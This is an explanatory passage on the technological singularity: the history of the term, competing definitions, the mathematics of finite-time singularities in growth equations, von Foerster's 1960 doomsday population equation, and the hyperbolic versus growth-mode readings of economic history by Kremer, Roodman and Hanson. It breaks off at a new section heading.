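# Accounts of the technological singularity: trend extrapolation and other models of radical change

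## What "technological singularity" means and how growth is described

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that earlier patterns of life and the usual methods of forecasting no longer apply. Some people reach the idea by extending curves of population, economic output or computing power, while others reason about machines that design better machines, or start from cosmology. They often disagree about what the term means, and an argument for a singularity in one sense may not support a singularity in another.

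The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary of a friend of 25 years, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam describes this in one sentence, without saying which of them chose the word or mentioning a date, a cause or intelligent machines. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. It is unclear whether they meant it in that exact sense.

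Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the modern use of the term in a 1983 opinion article and a widely read essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the essay, he quoted Ulam's sentence and added that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman intelligence. Without it, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The term could therefore already mean either very fast change of any kind or change caused specifically by superhuman intelligence.

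### Nine definitions and three schools

More meanings followed. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected the ones in use. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change along with it.
- Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of still better tools.
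- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter again, in a strong feedback loop.
- Superintelligence: minds far beyond the human level appear, by whatever route.
- Prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so capable, that nobody can forecast the future from present knowledge.
- Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies.
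- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis forces different dynamics.
- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when change stops speeding up and starts to slow.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

Many of these can hold without the others. Superintelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. The machines pass through the narrow human range and keep improving at the same rate. The crossing would look sudden because people are bad at distinguishing between systems of very low intelligence. Accelerating change can also occur without superhuman intelligence, as in von Neumann's version.

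Some meanings of "technological singularity" can apply without others. For example, Sandberg illustrates a prediction horizon, the point beyond which forecasting fails, with a market model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand set price and quantity in turn. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic, and a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially until any forecast is worthless. Other meanings are incompatible, because the same quantity cannot both pass an inflexion point, where its growth starts to slow, and grow to infinity without slowing.

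In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of the term (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate sense (an intelligence explosion) and a strict sense (speed and intelligence both go to infinity). He also separates intelligence from speed, since machines might think ever faster without thinking any better, or the reverse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished three schools in the debate in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. The accelerating-change school holds that new technology speeds up further technological change, so we should expect more change than in the recent past. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. The event-horizon school expects minds smarter than ours to make the future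 different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because predicting a superhuman mind would take an equally capable mind. The intelligence-explosion school argues that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

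Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's rate of chip improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future will stay predictable and that progress will continue at its human pace. Each of the other two schools denies one of these assumptions.

The strong event-horizon claim is the least convincing of the set. Its stock example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot predict its moves can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

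### Kinds of growth

Much of the quantitative argument comes down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is whatever is growing, such as population, output or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much the speed depends on A's current size. With r = 0, growth is linear, and A gains the same amount in every unit of time. With r = 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest, and doubling A doubles its speed. With r = 2, doubling A quadruples its speed.

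Take k = 1 and start at A = 1. The table gives the times at which A reaches various sizes.

| r | Growth | A = 2 | A = 4 | A = 8 | A = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1,023 |
| 1/2 | quadratic | 0.83 | 2 | 3.66 | 62 |
| 1 | exponential | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 6.93 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

In the exponential row, every doubling takes 0.69 time units, however large A has become. In the hyperbolic row, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. These times add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1. The solution, A = 1/(1 − t), grows without bound as t approaches 1, which is the date of the model's finite-time singularity.

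The curve becomes infinite at a finite time for any exponent r above 1. With the same k and starting point, that time is t = 1/(r − 1), which is 10 for r = 1.1 and 100 for r = 1.01. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Dates read off a fitted curve need caution, because a small change in r can move them a lot. Raising r from 1.1 to 1.2 brings the singularity forward from t = 10 to t = 5. The starting value also matters. With r = 2 and a start at A = 2, the curve becomes infinite at t = 0.5.

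Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. In the equation above, all super-exponential growth is hyperbolic and has a singularity, but super-exponential growth in general need not have one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log(A). Starting from A = 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The doubling times keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, and A is finite at every date. Similarly, if some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the growth would be super-exponential but would never reach a singularity.

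Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord observes that it is unclear which description is better.

The remaining pattern is the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling K. To get it, multiply exponential growth by a braking term:

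dA/dt = A(1 − A/K)

While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and has almost no effect on growth. With a ceiling of a million and a starting value of 1 again, the logistic curve is at 999 when an exponential curve reaches 1,000, a gap too small for any historical data set to reveal. When the exponential reaches 100,000, the gap is 9%. When it reaches a million, the logistic curve is at half that and has begun to slow. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with a ceiling and provides very little information about where the ceiling is.

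The limit on growth can also change. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette considered a population whose inventions raise the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people it can feed. They showed that if carrying capacity rises faster than in proportion to the population, the term that limits growth drops out of the logistic equation and growth becomes hyperbolic.

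### What an infinite value means

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg writes that "few, if any" find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anybody working on such models believes in it. The most direct reason is that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Growth that needs matter or energy must eventually slow to that rate, which is far below exponential.

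In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman notes that models of this kind treat innovation as infinitely many tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and these delays are also enough to rule out infinite values, though very large ones remain possible.

Some economists have rejected the equation because it implies infinite growth by a finite date. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen formalized the objection for the growth of knowledge. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and if r is below 1, it starts from nothing at a date in the finite past. They considered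 both implausible, which left only r = 1, where growth is exponential.

Sandberg replies that the argument assumes a highly simplified model must hold for all time, which no one expects of other models. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark the limits of the theories. Sandberg's reply seems right, because an absurd value at one date is no evidence that the equation fits badly long before it.

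The usual reading is that the growth trend must break down by the singular date. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" which "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, similarly explained that he chose the word because a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

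If growth in the table's hyperbolic row hit a ceiling just after A reached 1,024, the equation would still have been correct over a thousandfold increase and wrong only for the last thousandth of a time unit. The equation cannot hold beyond the singular date, and it may break down much earlier. It also does not describe what comes next, which could be a still faster kind of growth, a collapse or a gentle slowdown. Johansen and Sornette found that the growth rate of world population had peaked around 1970, some eighty years before their singular date, and took this as a sign that the transition had probably begun. If the prediction is interpreted this broadly, it is hard to see what would count against it.

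A few infinities are harmless. In one of Johansen and Sornette's equations, the population is finite at the critical date and only its rate of growth becomes infinite. Ord gives a more practical example, the average time a machine runs between failures. If that time becomes infinite, the machine has stopped making mistakes on the task and its reliability has reached 100%, which is a finite value.

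### Curves and mechanisms

Two forecasters can use the same equation for different reasons, one because it fits the past and the other because of a view about what drives growth. Roodman gives the example of a 2020 forecast of the coronavirus in the United States by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The forecasters took the hump-shaped course of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to American figures and used the curve to predict the rest, without modelling how the virus passes from person to person. Trend extrapolation of this kind relies on whatever shaped the past continuing to operate, and the main test is whether the next data points land on the curve. A causal model states what drives the growth, for instance that richer societies invest more in research, or that AI systems can take over the design of their successors. Critics can then test each link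 separately, even before any acceleration shows up in the data. The two approaches can overlap, as in Roodman's own curve for world output, which is an extrapolation whose equation is also a special case of standard economic growth models. The historical record offers little help with an intelligence explosion, however. Fitting a curve to history presupposes a process that is already under way, as Sandberg points out, and a feedback loop between machines may not have started yet. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the proposed mechanism, which can seem sound even if a part is missing.

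## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

One well-known extrapolation to a finite-time singularity has already passed its date. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois who also worked on cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960 with two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to its subtitle, human population would approach infinity on the date in the title "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

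### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population gets denser. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that creatures able to communicate might be an exception. People form coalitions, and once these are large enough, humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then cope better with hazards and live better, so its growth rate would rise with its size. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) explains the difference by saying that people, unlike bacteria, can think. The economist Michael Kremer later built a growth model on the similar idea that larger populations produce more inventions.

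In the 1960 article the idea takes this form:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the general growth equation of the previous section with r = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, r is above 1, so the model has a finite-time singularity, and the population data determine only when it occurs.

To find the date, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. They then chose the constants that brought the curve closest to the estimates:

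N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The curve typically differs from the estimates by about 7%. The fitted k of 0.99 makes r about 2.01, almost exactly the hyperbolic case, in which the time to the next doubling is about half the time left before the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that on this curve the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

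The authors gave the date an error of five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032. They also worked out how close earlier rulers could have come to the right date with the same equation and the data of their day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. In each case the error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining. Errors of that kind shrink simply because the date gets nearer, even if the forecasting doesn't improve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also uses the Charlemagne example, and concludes that statistical error makes a reliable estimate of such a date almost impossible.

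### How long the equation held

The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 (1 January) | 8.3 (October) |

For three decades the equation underestimated the world's population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that the equation began to fail around 1993. The two dates nearly agree, since the predicted and actual populations crossed at about that time, at some 5.6 billion.

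Other writers date the failure much earlier. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says population left the curve within a few years of the article, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a gap that was evident from the late 1970s. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at growth rates instead of totals. The equation required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.7% in 1970 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth reached 2.1% around 1970, by Johansen and Sornette's figures, and then declined. Population had therefore risen above the curve, which didn't catch up until the 1990s. The good match of the 1980s was partly luck, because actual growth was already slowing while the equation required it to speed up.

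The prediction failed mainly because people had fewer children. MacEachern puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) suggests that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. The decline undermines the reasoning behind the curve as well as the curve itself. Von Foerster and his colleagues treated the growth rate as a rough measure of living standards, so better conditions would go with faster growth. After 1960, living standards rose in most of the world while birth rates fell.

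Even with high birth rates, the population could not have followed the curve much longer. By 2002 the curve required the whole world to grow by 4% a year, a rate hardly any country has sustained through births alone. By the middle of 2025 it required the population to double in less time than a pregnancy takes. A model that counts people in discrete steps, say once a generation, avoids the infinity because a finite population can add only a finite number of people at each step. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* makes this point about hyperbolic models in general.

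### A forecast, a joke or a warning

In 1960, the press took the article at face value. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations" instead of a mystic's revelation.

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, so the authors only had to choose among a few days. But Cohen also pointed out that, with an error of more than five years on each side, the data did not support any particular day. MacEachern regards the 1960 article as serious analysis with deliberate showmanship, and doubts that its authors believed humanity would end on that date.

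Their text supports this view. They sided with the optimists of the time, who thought that farming and industry would keep up with population, and concluded that people a few generations later would have enough to eat but would be "squeezed to death" by their own numbers. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the average family to a little above two children, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one option. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. They also mentioned a recent proposal to send people into space instead, and said their only regret was that nobody could give the travellers a permit to come back.

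*Science* published a retrospective on the article in 2026, Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha, whom von Foerster had helped early in his career, replied within weeks with *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recalling the article's innovation in modelling, its successful predictions and its eventual failure, but thinks he missed its tongue-in-cheek character. Rocha, who had discussed the equation with von Foerster, says it was meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for predicting human population, and that humanity should regulate its own growth before the planet's limits did so. He also argues more generally that past data cannot be used to predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

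Rocha's claim about regulation is well supported, because the article explicitly proposes it. The larger lesson is harder to find there. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, since they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. They also expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding people for at least three more generations. Rocha may be reporting a view that von Foerster formed later, or one he already held but left out of the article. The article reads best as a conditional warning that also contains a real forecast about food. That forecast has done well so far. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, judges that human ingenuity did keep the world mostly fed.

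If it was a warning, an ordinary 13 November neither refutes it nor shows that it worked. Average family size has fallen to roughly the level the authors wanted, but nobody built a global peoplo-stat. Some governments restricted births, China's most strictly, while in much of the world couples chose smaller families. Cohen faults von Foerster for making no allowance for this choice.

### Later dates and curves without an infinity

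One response to the equation's poor fit was to use a later date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses the same kind of hyperbola with a singularity near 2040, and reports no clear deviation from it yet. The original equation gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion. The revised one gives 8 billion, so it was also too high by then, though by much less.

Johansen and Sornette tried to pin the date down in their 2001 study. Singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all gave tolerable fits to the population record, and when they let a simple power law choose its own date, it chose 2078. They therefore added oscillations around the curve, alternating spells of faster and slower growth that crowd together as the singularity approaches:

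N ≈ A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

The first two terms are the power law, with its singularity at t_c, and the third adds the oscillations. These are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time remaining before t_c, and in the best fit each cycle is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If one peak came 540 years before t_c, the next would come 200 years before it, then 74, then 27. The best fit put t_c at 2056. Johansen and Sornette then refitted the equation to altered versions of the data, with a few early or late points removed or one recent point added, and got 2052, give or take ten years.

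This is weaker evidence than the narrow range suggests. The new equation has seven adjustable constants, compared with four in the simple power law, so we would expect it to fit more closely. The record had only four points up to 1500, and Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that the figures for past centuries come from statistical models. The data ending in 1970 gave a clearly different result, which they left out of their range.

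They were more impressed that a related equation, fitted to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, gave a date of 2053. They took the agreement as a sign that population and the economy drive each other towards the same change of regime. They argued that more inventions of the familiar kind could not prevent this change, because inventions feed the acceleration. Nor did they see the slowdown in population growth as a problem for their view. They compared it to a coin spinning down on a table, which wobbles faster and faster, at a rate that would become infinite in the ideal equations, until friction stops it. They suggested that something like friction was also slowing population growth. Their scenarios for what comes afterwards included a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and settlement of other planets, which might lead to another singularity centuries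 later.

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had already removed the infinity in 1996. In a simple hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t_s − t)², which becomes infinite at the singular date t_s. Kapitza put an extra term in the denominator:

dN/dt = C / ((t_s − t)² + τ²)

The constant τ hardly matters far from t_s, where growth is hyperbolic as before. Near t_s, τ keeps the denominator above zero, so the yearly increase peaks at C/τ² and then declines, and population levels off at πC/τ. The former doomsday date, t_s, becomes the time of fastest growth, when population is halfway to its ceiling. This is a singularity only in the "inflexion point" sense on Sandberg's list.

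Kapitza first expected the yearly increase in population to peak around 2007 and later moved the date to 2000, by which time the peak had already passed. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, argues that neither date fits. He plots 1 divided by the population, which under hyperbolic growth falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date. The data from 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, but it reaches zero in 2030, which is also when the yearly increase should peak in Kapitza's model.

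Yakovenko also disputes that one hyperbola fits two thousand years of data. He finds a much slower curve up to about 1700, after which the yearly increase roughly quadrupled, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. For the years since 2000, when the data bend away from the straight line, he proposes an equation in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The peak already looks too low, given the estimate of 8.3 billion for October 2026, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The fall looks even less likely, because his curve is symmetrical, so population must drop as steeply as it rose, and he doesn't explain how births and deaths would produce such a drop. UN demographers, who do model births and deaths, projected in 2024 a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

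The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen drew a different conclusion from the slowdown. Sandberg reports that Heylighen sees a shift from having many children to having fewer and investing more in each. Further growth would then depend more on technology and less on the number of people. That could be right, but it keeps the accelerating curve by changing what the curve measures, so it needs support from data on technology or output.

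## Economic history: one accelerating curve or a sequence of growth modes

World population growth stopped accelerating when people began having fewer children, but that doesn't settle whether economic growth will accelerate again. Growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, has certainly sped up over the long run. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Some economists see a single curve that has been accelerating since prehistory. Others see a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Both readings allow for an enormous speed-up this century, but the poor quality of the ancient figures and the slower growth of recent decades are problems for both.

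### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the single curve its best-known explanation. He starts with a world whose output Y depends on its population p, its technology A and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is A/p^(1 − α), which rises as technology improves and falls as the population grows.

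Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income is above some level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. Income therefore always returns to ȳ, and technology determines how many people there are:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people, none of them any richer.

The last assumption concerns inventions. A better plough costs the same to invent whether a hundred people use it or a million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where g is the inventiveness of one person. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

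dp/dt = (g/(1 − α)) p²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, which gives almost exactly the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960. But Kremer derived the equation from ideas already common in economics.

The curve stays hyperbolic even if inventions get harder to find, so that each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^α, which makes r equal to 1 + α. If α is two-thirds, r is about 1.67, still well above 1.

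Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 humans, to 1990. He found that annual growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and that it was close to zero when population was close to zero, as the model predicts. When he estimated the exponent r from the data instead of assuming it, he got values from 1.9 to 2.4. The table compares his straight line with the estimates he fitted it to.

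| Year | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation comes from modern times. Ancient growth rates were all tiny fractions of a percent, so the line can be wrong by a factor of almost twenty in 4000 BC and still fit well overall. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the share of variation it explained fell to 62%, although the slope hardly changed.

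Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas had separated around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

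That figure treats every order as equally likely, although the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reproduce the Old World's population density, Kremer had to assume people were about six times as inventive as his world data implied, and the model still gave the Americas only a sixth of their estimated density. The comparison is decent evidence that larger populations invent more, but it only weakly supports this particular curve.

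Kremer didn't expect population to become infinite. In the full version of his model, births take time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise as technological progress speeds up. Based on fertility studies, he assumes that people above a certain income have fewer children, so population growth eventually slows.

### Adding chance to the curve

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* is Roodman's plain-language account of a model that applies the same idea to output and adds random shocks. In the technical paper behind it, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the equation is roughly

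growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + shock

Here Y is gross world product and s reflects how much of it people reinvest. The constant δ, negative in his estimates, accounts for how what they have built or learned wears out. The exponent B determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. It equals r − 1 in the general growth equation, so it is zero for exponential growth and positive for hyperbolic growth. The shocks arrive at every instant and their effects accumulate. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything that depends on wheels.

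Using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman found a B of 0.55, give or take 0.05, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, a close match, although he fitted the model to the same figures. Starting from the 2019 economy, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. That probability is conditional on the equation being correct.

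Roodman tested how the projected date changes with different data. Raising or lowering all the older figures, with the largest changes for the most ancient, kept the date between 2043 and 2050. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC gave 2041, and also using annual figures after 1950 gave 2060. These results are reassuring about errors that all run in one direction, but the tests don't cover errors in opposite directions, such as a figure for AD 1 that is too low and one for 1500 that is too high.

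Other versions of the model did worse. When he set its starting point at a million years ago, it implied a 98% chance that humanity's growth would never take off. When he fitted it to income per person, income became infinite before 6600 BC in the typical simulated history.

Roodman takes the infinity to mean that output may grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth may destroy something it depends on. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output took off as before, but resources then collapsed and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

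### Three eras and a possible fourth

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted much the same record as a series of eras. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) covers two million years, using the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output but different figures for prehistory. Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean an era in which the economy doubles at a steady pace. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually takes it over.

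To join an old mode x to a new mode y, Hanson used the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is a simple sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, as when farmers displace hunters from their land, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fit values of a were 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up | Doublings of output |
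|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold | 9.2 by 2000 |

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is an estimate of the rate growth was heading toward. When Hanson wrote, the economy was still doubling about every 15 years. In his model, the transition to industrial growth is so gradual that it is only half complete in 2020.

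Hanson preferred this to a hyperbola because it fit the data more closely, with an average error of 1.7% rather than 10%. The best-fitting hyperbola also became infinite in 2004. But his curve has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three, which explains some of the better fit.

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing it by the earlier speed-up factors, 246 and 144, gives new doubling times of about nine and sixteen days. He calculated that if such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than in the previous two million. In a later version, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

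The date is harder to estimate. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson therefore also counted doublings only while a mode was dominant, which gave 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. If industrial output doubles every 6.3 years from 2020, the industrial mode would reach hunting's count in about 2075 and farming's in about 2067.

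Two jumps between three modes are very little evidence. Hanson added a third case, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years before humans appeared. Growth sped up about 150-fold from there to hunting, in line with the later two jumps, but as he acknowledged, brain size isn't economic output. When he refitted his model to data ending in 1900, the industrial doubling time was almost unchanged at 6.4 years, but the takeover moved from 2020 to 2060. On that evidence, his method estimates a mode's speed better than its date.

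Hanson thought a new growth mode would probably come from computers that can substitute for most human labour. He cited forecasts that desktop computers would match the raw computing ability of the human brain in the mid-2020s, and his own economic model of machine labour, in which the economy doubles in a year or less.

### How much the ancient figures can show

Both readings rely on figures that are partly guesswork. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The figures for prehistory are even less reliable. Roodman noticed that one of Hanson's two prehistoric estimates, half a million people, appears to be an arithmetic error, because the area and density in the original source imply 9.65 million.

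The data sets also provide little independent confirmation of one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison, the main source for historical output, relied heavily on an existing population atlas for his pre-1500 estimates. Kremer used the same atlas, and De Long built his output series on Kremer's population figures. Estimates of ancient output are mostly population multiplied by an assumed income per person, which Roodman sets at $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. Measuring output instead of population therefore adds almost no new evidence about the distant past.

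Taken at face value, Kremer's figures support Hanson's account over several thousand years. Population grew by about 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.07% from AD 1 to 1600, although it was many times larger in the second period. It therefore doubled roughly every 900 years without accelerating, as in Hanson's farming era. But Kremer also reports that the atlas's compilers thought population rose after great inventions and then levelled off. If they filled gaps in the record with this in mind, the steps in the data may partly reflect their assumption.

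Garfinkel fitted a growth equation to data like Kremer's up to 1700 and estimated B at about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth. He concluded that there is almost no evidence of a long hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and that a single change in the growth rate around that time explains the data at least as well.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed about the data but drew a different conclusion. If the world grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had always grown at that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1. Nobody thinks it did, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the increase from AD 1 to 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is believable. So the case for acceleration between those two periods depends on knowing the population of AD 1 to better than a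 factor of about two, and Christiano accepted that we probably don't know it that precisely.

He still favoured the single curve because it has fewer adjustable constants and because growth after 1500, when the data are better, rose over several centuries instead of jumping. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look the same. He added that part of the rise probably came from potatoes and maize brought from the Americas, a one-off boost.

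Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as Kremer found, even though any B above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the objection, but it matters less for the period before 1700, where his estimate couldn't rule out a B of zero. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair for the whole record, but the figures from before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth followed a curve or a series of steps.

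### The missing acceleration since 1960

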